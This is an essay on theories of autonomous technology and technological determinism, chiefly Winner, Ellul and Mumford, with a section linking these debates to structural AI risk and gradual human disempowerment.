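# Theories of Autonomous Technology and Technological Determinism, and What They Anticipated about Structural AI Risk

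## What it means to say that technology is autonomous

To say that technology is autonomous is to claim that it develops by its own logic and that human purposes no longer effectively direct it. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Novelists and essayists worried about this throughout the nineteenth century. Between the 1930s and the 1990s, scholars developed the idea into theory, among them the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American critic Lewis Mumford, the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Herbert Marcuse, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the political theorist Langdon Winner and the historian Thomas Hughes. They gave different reasons for the claim, and some accepted only part of it.

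Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, a long survey of the idea, uses the phrase as a label for every view on which technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". Winner concedes at the start that calling technology autonomous sounds odd, since machines do not want anything, and traces the force of the word to Immanuel Kant. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when something outside rules it. The human will should rule technology from outside, so calling technology autonomous means that the human will no longer controls it.

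Technology can escape human control without any machine acquiring a mind. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom Winner quotes, described how states that joined science to industry grew powerful, so other states had to do the same, even those whose traditions did not incline them to. He concluded that the process had gone far beyond human control. Each government makes a decision, but none decides whether the world as a whole will industrialise.

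Critics have found such talk evasive. Seymour Melman, who wrote on the American military economy, replied that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that the picture of a runaway weapons system distracts from the officials who run it. Winner grants that the approach is one-sided and has sometimes been associated with fascist politics. Melman's point seems right wherever an identifiable person could have made a different choice and made it last. It applies less well to Heisenberg's case, where a government that abstained would have fallen behind.

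### Two theses that come apart

In *Introductory essay*, the opening chapter of a collection on the social shaping of technology, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) distinguish two claims that are both called determinism. The first, a theory of technology, is that technology changes because science advances or because technology follows its own logic, independently of society. People who treat Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip) as almost a law of nature think this way. The second, a theory of society, is that changes in technology cause changes in how people live together.

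The stirrup shows the difference. The historian Lynn White argued that it produced feudalism. Before the stirrup, a rider who swung a sword too hard was liable to fall off. With it, horse and rider could strike as one unit. But this way of fighting needed armour, war horses and years of training, which only a society that gave land to a class of mounted warriors could pay for.

Suppose the stirrup came out of a long run of small improvements to riding gear that nobody could have steered. Determinism would then be true as a theory of technology, but it could still be false as a theory of society. MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Now suppose a Frankish king weighed the stirrup against other ways of equipping an army and could have turned it down. The theory of technology would be false, but the theory of society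 could still hold if, once his power rested on mounted warriors, the king had to find them land whether he wanted to or not.

MacKenzie and Wajcman read White's account as a parable. Other conditions had to be in place among the Franks, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and the chance to seize land and hand it out. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept a modest version of the theory of society, because technology plainly matters to social life, but they reject the theory of technology. Their reason is partly political. People who believe that technology just changes will ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it.

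This last point holds even if the belief is false. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith and Marx, 1994), a collection of essays by historians and other scholars, separates the question of whether determinism is true from the history of belief in it. One contributor, Rosalind Williams, traces the belief to Turgot and Condorcet, French Enlightenment writers who expected civilisation to advance in step with science and technology. People acted on that expectation, and Williams concludes that "not machines but people create technological determinism".

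### The instrumental view

All the theorists of autonomy argue against the instrumental view of technology, which most people take for common sense. Winner divides this view into three propositions: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is a neutral means whose benefit or harm depends on its use. The view is old. Aristotle ranked craft above mere experience because a craftsman not only knows that a method works but can explain why.

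Winner doubts all three. Technical knowledge is now so specialised that each person understands only a small part of the equipment they depend on, and specialists are as ignorant as anyone else outside their own field. Control is also doubtful, because weapons programmes, motorways and power networks appear to expand by their own momentum, and innovations have consequences that nobody intended. Tools also favour some ends over others. Winner remarks that nobody would call the technologies of the industrial age neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

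The fact that no individual understands the whole does not show that people have jointly lost control of it, because a group can divide up the work of managing something that none of its members understands. The reply about neutrality is stronger because it applies even to a technology that works exactly as its makers wished.

In *Critical Theory of Technology*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg observes that if technology is neutral, its social and environmental damage consists of accidental side effects, and the only question left is whether the benefits outweigh them. Feenberg thinks this is a false choice because it leaves out the question of which technology to have. *Technology: Autonomous or Neutral* (1990), a paper in the philosophy of science, notes that the autonomous and neutral views both excuse the engineer. If technology runs by blind laws, nobody could have done otherwise, and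 if it is a neutral tool, the blame falls on whoever uses it.

### A word that grew

Part of the difficulty is that the meaning of "technology" has broadened. Winner reports that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries it was a minor term for the practical arts or the study of them, and people who meant machines, factories or crafts used those words. Webster's unabridged dictionary of 1909 still defined it as "industrial science, the science or systematic knowledge of the industrial arts". By the 1961 edition it had become "the totality of means employed by a people" to supply itself with the objects of material culture. Winner thought even this definition too narrow for ordinary speech, which by the 1970s also included methods of altering people's psychological states, and he warned that a word for everything "threatens to mean nothing".

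The growth of the word matters for the argument in two ways. A sentence such as "technology is out of control" now has a subject without edges, and evidence about one part of it slides over to the rest. To guard against this, Winner distinguishes *apparatus* (tools, machines, instruments), *technique* (skills, methods and routines), *organisation* (factories, bureaucracies, armies) and *network* (large systems that link people and apparatus over long distances). It is quite possible that a national power network resists redirection and that a hand drill does not. (Ellul gives "technique" a much broader sense than Winner does here, covering every method that people rationally choose for efficiency.)

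The wide meaning of "technology" also risks making determinism true by definition. If factories and bureaucracies count as technology, then much of society is already technology, and it is no discovery that technology shapes social life. Leo Marx, the literary historian who co-edited *Does Technology Drive History?*, suspected that the abstract noun contributes to the feeling of helplessness because it leads people to treat many separate devices and institutions as one thing with one direction. That may explain some of the feeling, but it can hardly explain all of it, since the large systems existed before anyone used the word for them.

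### Hard and soft determinism, and Bimber's three readings

Winner writes that the strongest form of technological determinism depends on two hypotheses. The first is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and the second is that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Few have defended both outright, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He described culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that each layer is the product of what lies beneath it.

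This is hard determinism, the claim that a given technology determines the social result. Soft determinism is the claim that technology is one cause among several, and that its effects vary with the setting. One objection to the hard version is that it is difficult to isolate any single cause of social change from climate, population, religion, markets and politics. Another is the case of Hero of Alexandria, the ancient inventor who built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. The engine remained a toy, and the cart was used to wheel gods onto the stage in plays. The soft version is consistent with such cases, but it may be too weak, because almost nobody denies that technology has some influence. To make a contestable claim, a soft determinist has to say how large the influence is and under what conditions it grows.

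Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who contributed to Smith and Marx's collection, sorted the claims by what is supposed to do the determining.

- On the *normative* reading, people come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity and stop arguing about political and ethical ends. Technology dominates because they have taken over its standards.
- On the *nomological* reading (from the Greek for "law"), history obeys laws under which a given state of technology leads to one social outcome, whatever people believe or want. The economist Robert Heilbroner's essay of 1967, *Do Machines Make History?*, is the usual example; Heilbroner's answer was that in some sense they do.
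- On the reading from *unintended consequences*, people choose their technologies freely but cannot foresee the effects, and so the results escape them.

Bimber then took the two words of the phrase literally. A theory is determinist only if it holds that earlier conditions and laws fix the outcome regardless of human wishes, and technological only if it holds that technology, in the narrow sense of physical artefacts, fixes that outcome. The normative reading fails because it attributes outcomes to human values. The unintended consequences reading fails because an unforeseen outcome need not have been a necessary one, and because legislation and wars also have unforeseen effects. Only the nomological reading meets both conditions. Using Karl Marx as the test case, Bimber concluded that a theory of history strict enough to satisfy that reading would be implausible, and he recommended dropping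 the language of determinism.

This is a persuasive clarification of the concepts, but it leaves the claim of autonomy largely untouched. A driver can lose control of a car even if the crash was not inevitable when the engine started. Ellul and Marcuse fit the normative reading better than any other, and Winner gives much of his attention to the gap between what people intend with a technology and what results. Their claims require evidence that people no longer effectively direct technology, but they don't require a law of history.

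### Marx, Veblen and Ogburn

The twentieth-century writers inherited older arguments. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Scholars have long disagreed about whether this makes Marx a determinist. Shaw argues in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* that it does, and Marx lends this reading some support when he says that Charlemagne's attempts to revive Roman forms failed because the productive forces of the time did not allow them. Others answer that in *Capital* the causation runs the other way, and the social relations of capitalism shape the machinery of the factory. Marx also called history nothing but the activity of men pursuing their ends, though with productive forces that they inherit and do not choose. Around 1900 the American economist Thorstein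 Veblen added that daily work with machinery trains people to think in terms of impersonal cause and effect, and wears away older habits of explanation. The sociologist William Ogburn held both of the theses that MacKenzie and Wajcman distinguish. With Dorothy Thomas, Ogburn argued in 1922 that inventions become inevitable once their components exist ("Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?"), citing the many inventions that several people had made independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that such duplicates often turn out to differ in important ways. Ogburn's better-known idea is *cultural lag*, in which technology changes first and institutions and customs follow some years later. In 1977 Winner called this "unfortunately" about the most profound general view available.

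### Why the debate has returned: structural AI risk

Artificial intelligence has revived interest in these arguments, largely because of a gap in how people classified its dangers. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts sorted harms into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions and requires neither a malfunction nor a malicious user. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, the trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to bring on a war that many of them entered defensively.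 One test of whether a risk is structural is whether it would stay about the same if a single person had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

Existing pressures can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

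Much as in Heisenberg's industrialising states, competent people respond sensibly to their circumstances, and together their responses produce an outcome none of them chose. Dafoe has defended a version of technological determinism based on competition, and later writers have extended the structural argument to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe think people can influence these structural conditions. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases in which governments jointly held off the dangers of a technology, at least for a time. Ellul would have doubted that such agreements amount to control, since the states that sign them still depend on technical progress in everything else.

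## Ellul's theory of self-augmenting technique

That doubt about treaties follows from a theory that Ellul, who taught law at Bordeaux, set out in *The Technological Society* (1954). The French edition attracted little attention, but in 1961 the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre, whose staff found a translator. Alfred Knopf published the English edition in 1964, and Winner later drew on it heavily. The sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote the foreword, thought the essential point was that technique has its effects "without plan; no one wills it or arranges that it be so".

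### What Ellul means by technique

*From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015), which defends Ellul's relevance today, begins with his definition of technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. Machines are only a part of it. Ellul's examples include shaving, the Normandy landings and the cremation of thousands of deportees. He also includes economic planning, the organisation of armies and offices, and what he calls human techniques, which people apply to other people, such as medicine, vocational guidance and propaganda.

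People have always had methods. Someone who picks fruit learns to climb the tree with little effort and to tell ripe fruit from unripe, and Ellul calls this a technical operation. The *technical phenomenon* is newer, and it begins when people deliberately compare their methods. A smith in Bechuanaland (now Botswana) arrived at the shape of a sword by habit and imitation. The anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, by contrast, tabulated the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows, and with such a table people can compare many shapes and keep only the best. They use reason first to multiply the available methods and then to reduce them to one. Once people see the gain, they look for similar gains in fields they had left to chance or custom. Hanks and Hanks compare this to what the sociologist Max Weber called rationalisation.

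Ellul treats the rationality and artificiality of modern technique as too obvious to need much argument. He concentrates on five other characteristics: automatism, self-augmentation, unity ("monism" in translation), universality and autonomy.

### Automatism of choice

Automatism means that efficiency determines which method people use. Ellul argues that once engineers have measured two methods, people don't really choose between them, just as they don't choose whether 4 is greater than 3. A person still makes the decision, but "a machine could effect the same operation". The same pressure works against people who do without technique. Ellul thinks a government that meets hostile propaganda with appeals to culture or religion will lose, so it has to use propaganda too. An individual can either keep to traditional methods and lose to competitors who don't, or win by adopting the new methods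 and submitting to them.

The argument from competition is plausible wherever rivals can defeat those who abstain, as in Heisenberg's account of the industrialising states. The comparison with arithmetic is weaker. 3 and 4 differ on one scale, but methods usually differ on several. One may be cheaper and another safer, so somebody has to decide how much each quality matters. Ellul comes close to admitting this when he discusses firms that dispersed factories they had earlier concentrated. He explains that the old arrangement had proved less efficient "from another point of view", but does not say who chose that point of view.

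Some of Ellul's own evidence is awkward for his theory. He reports that capitalist firms bought patents on new machines to keep the machines out of use, and sometimes bought working machinery and destroyed it, as happened with England's largest glass factory in 1933. He inferred that capitalism was obstructing technique and that technique would crush it. Capitalism has survived, and the patents are better evidence that owners can hold back an efficient method when it is unprofitable for them.

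### How technique augments itself

Ellul's theory centres on self-augmentation, which he states as two laws: within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically rather than arithmetically.

Technique augments itself partly because each advance makes others possible. The internal-combustion engine led to the car and the submarine. Operational research, a set of methods for making military decisions, also worked for decisions of almost any kind. Techniques also combine. Ellul's example is modern propaganda, which came out of techniques of communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If combinations of any size count, each new technique doubles the total, which is strictly a geometric progression.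 Ellul doesn't do this calculation, and most combinations would be useless, but this is the reasoning behind his second law.

Technique also creates problems that only more technique can solve. To make housework easier, manufacturers sold units that grind kitchen waste and wash it down the sink. The waste polluted the rivers. Bacteria can break it down, but they need a lot of oxygen, so engineers had to work out how to put oxygen into a river.

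Most technical progress consists of small improvements by anonymous people. The steam engine improved through a long series of minor alterations. Thousands of teachers adjust the methods of a few educational pioneers, and factory workers put their ideas into suggestion boxes. Once enough improvements have accumulated, any competent person who tries can take the next step. Ellul notes that by 1939 physicists in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had brought atomic research to almost the same point. His account extends Ogburn's argument from simultaneous invention to a whole civilisation.

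The history of textiles illustrates how these processes combine. After 1733 the flying shuttle let weavers work faster, and they needed more yarn than spinners could supply. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, and soon spinners made more yarn than weavers could use. Edmund Cartwright then built his power loom. One loom used only a small part of an engine's power, so owners put many looms together, and a room full of looms needed a layout, regular hours and a production plan. The factories made more than people nearby could buy, so merchants and bankers developed credit, insurance and the limited company to finance and sell the goods, while railways with fixed timetables carried them. Workers crowded into cities around the machines. The cities needed planners and, Ellul adds, mass amusements to make city life bearable. In the end only the state could coordinate all this, and it used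 education and propaganda to win the willing effort it could not get by force.

At every step, somebody wanted something and decided to act. The weaver wanted yarn, Hargreaves wanted to spin more of it, and the mill owner wanted full use of an engine he had paid for. None of them wanted, or could have pictured, the society that resulted. Ellul insists that people take part willingly. He writes that modern people are enthusiastic about technique and "they all work at it", and that technical progress and common human effort "come to the same thing". But he denies that these people, singly or together, choose where technical progress leads.

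He does not always put this carefully. In one paragraph human beings are "always necessary", and in the next "the human being does not play a part". The two statements are compatible if he means that people are necessary but replaceable, so that if Hargreaves had done something else, another person would have met the shortage of yarn. (AI systems that do AI research make even "always necessary" doubtful.)

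As evidence of automatic growth, Ellul says that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. Fifteen doublings is an increase of more than thirty thousand times, which could not continue for long without running out of people. The figure also suggests that invention may have accelerated because societies trained and paid far more inventors. If so, the people who approve those budgets could slow invention by funding fewer of them.

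### Unity, universality and autonomy

Ellul calls technique a unity because techniques depend on one another so closely that nobody can keep the good ones and discard the bad. He rejects the instrumental view that only the use of a technique can be at fault. A man may kill his neighbour with a car, but we learn nothing about cars from his crime. For Ellul, a technique is itself the most efficient way of using something, so moralists who want people to use it by some other standard are asking for it to stop being a technique.

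Ellul's best example is the insecticide DDT. Its backers first announced that it was harmless to warm-blooded animals. By 1951 researchers had found that it poisons them when dissolved in fat, that treated cows pass it into their milk, and that calves fed on the milk develop rickets. Farmers had wanted a remedy quickly, and the harm appeared only after wide use, though nobody had misused the product.

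Ellul's example of the atomic bomb supports his theory less well. He argues that researchers had to develop the bomb before atomic power because the bomb was the simpler problem. But a controlled reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, before anyone had built a bomb. Ellul also grants that the state's interest in war decided where the money went. He answers that a state at peace would have funded neither the bomb nor atomic power. That may be true, but it concerns how governments spend money rather than what the physics required.

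Universality means that technique spreads to every country and, within each country, to every activity. Ellul thought India and Greenland might still have different civilisations, but the differences would come from a technician's calculations and no longer from the efforts of generations who lived there. A shared technique also lets strangers work together without understanding one another, just as a surgical team that knows an operation can perform it without speaking.

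Ellul concludes from all this that technique is autonomous. He claims that economic and political conditions no longer determine technical progress and that moral judgement does not limit it. One of his main examples is the police, who collect files because they need to know about everyone to be sure of catching criminals. In 1951 the Prefect of Police described files on anyone the police had ever suspected for any reason, and Ellul guessed that these would cover at least half of the adult men. No tyrant has to plan this, because even citizens who dislike the police want order and so find it hard to refuse them better methods.

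Ellul makes an exception for the laws of nature, though people find ways around those too. The first mechanised bakeries failed because dough is alive and does not suit machines. Manufacturers tried to change the bread but succeeded only once customers' taste had also changed. In his view, when a human purpose conflicts with an efficient method, people usually revise the purpose. Winner later called this reverse adaptation.

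### Computers and the absence of feedback

In *The Technological System*, first published in French in 1977, Ellul (1980) wrote that nobody could have spoken of a technological system twenty-five years earlier, when there had been only disorderly growth in many separate fields. Computers were now joining those fields together. An air traffic network works only if every aircraft stays in contact with a large number of control centres. A city can combine its census results and building permits with data on water, power and transport. Government ministries that had each paid their own staff could use one machine to do it, but they had to connect records they had kept secret from each other. Ellul called computers "the correlation factor in the technological system". He compared them to a nervous system, but warned readers not to take the comparison too far.

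Ellul dismissed the idea that computers think. He wrote that their translations were unintelligible, that chess-playing machines were still a fantasy, and that the computer had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot". These judgements no longer hold, since machines now translate fluently, beat every human chess player and prove new theorems. His argument about the system did not depend on them, because linking thousands of offices requires many computers but not intelligent ones. His prediction that people would trust the computer's numerical picture of the world more than their own experience has held up better.

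Ellul's most precise claim is that the resulting system lacks feedback. Feedback in his sense occurs when a system detects a bad result and changes the process that caused it, as a thermostat does with a furnace. Technical society mostly compensates instead, leaving the process running and adding something to deal with the damage. Ellul complained that builders had put up the same kind of cheap housing for twenty years because too many other decisions depended on it, although it was plainly disastrous for its residents. He said much the same of the supersonic airliner Concorde and a rubbish incinerator at Pau, which their backers carried through after the faults were obvious.

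Ellul thinks the technical system lacks feedback because of the kind of information feedback would need. Damage to people's daily rhythms or spontaneity shows up outside the technical sphere, and instruments measure it poorly or not at all. Computers could record some of it, but only people can bring it back to the engineers and officials who set the system's course. These intermediaries work inside the system and tend to judge by its standards. Ellul allows that technique can probably solve unemployment, pollution and population growth, since each calls for more of the same kind of effort. He thinks it cannot solve endlessly growing complexity or the loss of spontaneity, because that would require going back to the beginning and changing the whole system.

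Some evidence goes against Ellul's claim. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments cut off production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which is correction at the source. Hanks and Hanks ask how his theory fits with the successes of American environmentalists, who won the Clean Air Act and the Environmental Protection Agency. But these corrections came through politics, and only after the harm had become visible. So Ellul seems right that technical systems do not correct themselves, but he was too pessimistic about whether people can correct them from outside.

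### What could count against the theory

Critics often complain that Ellul's concept of technique, like the broad sense of "technology" that worried Winner, covers too much to be tested. His handling of apparent exceptions makes testing even harder. If a society gives up a harmful technique, Ellul counts the change as an improvement in technique. He treats centralised government as technical, but in the later book he says that regional autonomy also helps the system to run smoothly. The American writer Charles Reich welcomed long-haired engineers in bell-bottoms as the start of a new consciousness, and Ellul answers that they are still doing the same engineering. He argues that even films that attack technology, such as *Alphaville*, help people to accept it, because the real thing looks gentle by comparison. Each of these remarks is shrewd, but together they leave very little that he would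 accept as evidence against his theory.

Ellul replies that a concept is a tool, and that we should ask "Is looking at the facts in this way useful for understanding?" before asking whether things really are that way. Hanks and Hanks add that he never claimed each invention was inevitable. Nothing required the personal computer industry to grow up around San Jose, and plenty of products fail. On their reading, Ellul's theory is that people pursue and justify techniques in the name of efficiency, whether or not the techniques turn out to be efficient. This reading protects Ellul from easy refutations, but it gives up automatism as he stated it, in which efficiency determines the choice of technique as surely as 4 is greater than 3. Efficiency can't determine the choice that way if it is only what people appeal to.

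The philosopher David Roden's *In and Out of Control* keeps only part of Ellul's theory. Roden separates Ellul's account of what technique essentially is, which rests on efficiency, from Ellul's account of the conditions under which it becomes autonomous, which relies on ordinary causes that people can investigate. Roden argues that the two accounts conflict, because techniques can multiply as Ellul describes only if people can repeat them in different settings. A method for sorting punched cards, for example, can serve a census, a shop or a police force. Roden therefore drops the essence and explains how techniques get copied from one setting to another. On this version, technique may well be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, but there is no reason to think it imposes one particular set of values.

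This is probably the best form of the theory. Efficiency is always relative to a goal, and growth that nobody steers could serve comfort in one country and war in another. Ellul's prediction of a single world culture devoted to efficiency would then need more evidence than self-augmentation alone.

### The charge of turning an abstraction into an agent

Ellul writes that technique "worships nothing, respects nothing", that it tolerates no judgement from outside, and that it drives itself onward. These claims are open to the objection that he treats a word for many methods as a being with a will, and to Melman's complaint about talk of runaway systems.

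Ellul rejected the reading that technique has intentions. "The system has no intention and no objective. It merely rolls along," he wrote in the later book, adding that the people who serve it are convinced they are working for the good of humanity. In the same book he calls it an error to treat technology as self-sufficient, since no technology, "however autonomous it may be", can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context. He had explained in his 1964 foreword that he was describing a collective reality, which he believed exists independently of any individual, and had deliberately left out individual actions. Economists similarly describe markets without attributing wishes to them.

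One way to judge the objection is to rewrite Ellul's sentences with people as their subjects. "Technique eliminates every nontechnical activity" becomes roughly "people who keep to older methods lose to people who adopt new ones, and then give up or copy them", which is clear and often true. His statement that police techniques necessarily tend to turn the whole nation into a concentration camp is less convincing when rewritten. It becomes the claim that police officers will want to watch everyone and that nobody will stop them. The second half needs an argument, because courts and parliaments sometimes do stop them, and the abstract subject hides that need. Ellul does offer an argument when he discusses computer files. He says that a government that respects its citizens needs no law against misusing the files, and one that does not will ignore the law. But many governments fall between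 these extremes and obey laws they would have preferred not to have.

### Whether Ellul leaves a way out

Many of Ellul's contemporaries, including Galbraith, looked to the state to control technology. Ellul asks, "Has anyone ever laid eyes on such a state?" He argues that technicians prepare the decisions politicians make, and that the state gets much of its power from technique and so has little reason to restrain it. He doubts that voters can do better. One scientist listed seven questions that citizens must be able to answer before they can judge energy policy. Ellul replies that energy is only one of dozens of issues, and that the leading experts contradict each other on the answers.

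Readers have often taken Ellul for a fatalist, but *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, calls it unjust and superficial to describe him as a doomsayer, because his other writings and his religious commitments contain a message of freedom and hope. His 1964 foreword partly supports this. In it, he says he is describing a probable course, like a physician who knows that the patient may recover unexpectedly. He names three things that could prove him wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who see the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decide to change course. He does not think people in earlier societies were free, since taboo and ritual bound them too. He thinks freedom consists in overcoming necessity, and that the first free act is to recognise that necessity. He wrote that he did "not yet know" how to go further.

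This answers the charge of fatalism, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the foreword, where Ellul says that the acts and ideas of individuals do not "here and now" influence social, political or economic mechanisms. He could reply that a great many people's resistance might change what one person's cannot. But he never says how many people it would take, or what they would have to do. When Reich announced a mass change of consciousness a few years later, Ellul dismissed it because the engineers went on working exactly as before.

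## Mumford's megamachine

Lewis Mumford was more hopeful than Ellul that people could change course by changing their minds, because he thought the technical order had rested on belief from the beginning. He wrote about cities, architecture and technology for half a century, and his early work on machines was fairly optimistic. Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, an essay on Mumford and computers, writes that his outlook was darkened by the death of his son in the war in Italy in 1944 and by the atomic bombs of 1945. In the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), Mumford traced modern technology back about five thousand years, to Egypt and Mesopotamia. He argued that the first complex machine was made up of people, and he called it the megamachine.

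### A machine with human parts

Mumford meant the word "machine" literally. His 1966 article *The First Megamachine* adapts a definition from the engineer Franz Reuleaux, in which a machine is a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that works under human control to transmit motion and perform work. The definition does not require the parts to be metal, so they can be people. Mumford thought archaeologists had missed the human machine because it existed only while people obeyed. When they stopped, it broke up and left only its products behind.

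His main evidence is the Great Pyramid at Giza. It was over 480 feet high, and the sides of its base, each about 755 feet long, differ by less than eight inches. The slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. By Mumford's account, the builders had copper chisels, sledges, ramps and levers, but no wheels or pulleys. He concluded that the result must be explained by how the workers were organised, since their equipment was too simple to account for it. He put the workforce at 100,000 men, or roughly 10,000 horsepower.

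The megamachine's working parts were labourers. Skilled craftsmen did the fine work, and officials drafted a much larger force of unskilled men from the farms every quarter. Each man had a narrow, fixed task, and another could take his place. The king sent orders through his chief architect to overseers and gang bosses, and punished disobedience with torture, mutilation or death.

A king could not give orders to a whole country in person, so he also needed what Mumford calls transmission gear, a bureaucracy of scribes, messengers and stewards who passed commands down without altering them. Information also had to travel back up. Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, points out that written orders let a ruler establish who had failed to carry them out, and that the earliest writing recorded grain, cattle and other goods in temple stores. The same officials collected the taxes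 that fed the workers. Mumford adds that no bureaucracy could have governed a thousand small workshops, each with its own traditions and pride, so royal control was limited to very large projects.

The last component was a priesthood. Mumford held that armed men alone could not have produced such a concentration of effort, because it needed at least the passive consent of the whole community. Priests secured this consent by presenting the king as a god or a god's agent. They also maintained the calendar, watched the stars and read omens, but kept this knowledge secret because outsiders who understood it would have noticed the mistakes. When rebels overthrew the Old Kingdom, the Egyptian writer Ipuwer complained that they had revealed the secrets of the temple. Mumford compared this to publishing classified information.

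The "myth of the machine" in his title is the belief that such a system is "absolutely irresistible" and benefits those who do not oppose it. He considered this belief the megamachine's one lasting contribution.

In Mumford's account, organisation came long before mechanical equipment, the reverse of the order in Ogburn's theory of cultural lag. He is also a poor example of a technological determinist in Bimber's strict sense, because he attributes historical change mainly to the ambitions of kings and the beliefs of their subjects, and little of it to physical artefacts.

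### The modern military and industrial state

In *The Pentagon of Power*, the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) looks for the same parts in the modern state. He argues that the state took over the powers that absolute monarchs had claimed personally, and used them more sweepingly. Compulsory military service revived the pharaoh's draft, and Stalin's Soviet Union revived government by terror. The Soviet Union even mummified its dead leaders, a parallel Mumford admits looks almost too neat.

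Mumford's closest match to the ancient megamachine is the American project to build the atomic bomb. The wartime president served as the king and a secret group of scientists as the priesthood, while the bureaucracy, the armed forces and industry expanded around them. The arrangement outlasted the war. Mumford describes it as spreading from airfields and bomb factories into universities and firms, and costing more than fifty billion dollars a year during the Cold War. He thought a permanent threat of war was the surest way to hold otherwise independent institutions together.

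The modern megamachine differs from the ancient one in two main ways. Its builders have replaced many of the human parts, which sometimes disobeyed, with automatic equipment. Later writers on AI ask what follows if a system no longer needs its human parts. The modern megamachine also has no visible king. Mumford thought even the managers and scientists at the top were trapped by the organisation they had invented. Loeb notes that by 1970 Mumford was giving the king's place to a central computer that would register every action and conversation.

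The comparison fits the bomb project well, where a few identifiable people gave secret orders to many others who did not know the purpose of their work. It fits a consumer economy much less well, where rival firms respond to prices and nobody commands the whole. The parallel between scientists and a priesthood is also imperfect outside weapons work, because most scientists publish their methods and gain by exposing each other's errors.

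### Authoritarian and democratic technics

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) had already argued that the megamachine represents only one of two technical traditions. "Technics" is his word for tools together with the skills and organisation that go with them. Authoritarian technics depends on central control of large systems, and is immensely powerful but unstable. Democratic technics is small-scale production that the craftsman or farmer actively directs, even when using machines. It is weaker, but it spreads widely, requires little and recovers quickly from disaster. Mumford's examples are the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of Athens, which no official directive influenced.

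The two traditions existed side by side for most of history. While around nine-tenths of the population farmed, most people worked in villages that resisted absorption into the larger system. Even the Roman Empire found it convenient to collect its taxes and leave local communities a good deal of self-government. The villages could survive if the megamachine collapsed. Mumford feared that modern technology would eliminate this village base.

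The distinction conflates the size of a system with who controls it. A small workshop can have a tyrannical master, and voters can control a public water system that serves millions. Mumford's own definition of democracy, which gives final authority to the whole community, doesn't specify how large the community may be. He replies that democracy is clearest in groups whose members know each other, and that central systems are most efficient when the people in them have no purposes of their own. This is a reason to expect large systems to drift towards authoritarian control, but it doesn't show that all of them must.

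### The bargain

Ancient kings relied heavily on force, and modern governments in the West mostly do not. Mumford attributes the difference to a bargain he calls a "magnificent bribe". The system offers everyone food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education on a scale that few people had ever enjoyed. In return, people must ask only for what the system provides, and must take all of it in the quantities the system requires. Mumford grants that the goods are real and that sharing them out honours a democratic principle. He objects that people give up their independence to get them, and that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains".

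This lets Mumford explain why people consent, which Ellul's comparison of technical choice with arithmetic does not. People go along because they get something they want, and they may be right to want it. A historian who reviewed the second volume for The New York Review of Books in November 1970 observed that most of the world's population believed, with good reason, that modern technology had brought large gains. No earlier society had abolished famine or acute poverty on a large scale for long. The reviewer recalled the famines of 1867–70, which stretched from India to Spain and which history books hardly mention.

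The word "bribe" is therefore fair only if the goods come as a package that nobody can split. Mumford's own examples suggest that people sometimes can split it. He welcomed a move in childbirth from rigid hospital routine towards letting mothers take the initiative, and these mothers had not given up medicine. Loeb defends the claim better by adding a second stage, which he calls blackmail. A person gains little by joining a social network that everyone already uses, but loses a lot by leaving it. At that stage people may see the drawbacks clearly and still have too much to lose by refusing.

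### Why Mumford thought the course could change

Mumford insisted in 1964 that he was giving a warning, not a prediction. Ellul denied that technics could ever be democratic, whereas Mumford believed that a democratic tradition had survived and that people could build on it. He also thought the megamachine had a weak point. Swer (2003) explains in *The road to Necropolis* that the system can operate only because people share the belief that a machine is the best model for organising life. If they lost that belief, they would stop giving the system the obedience it depends on.

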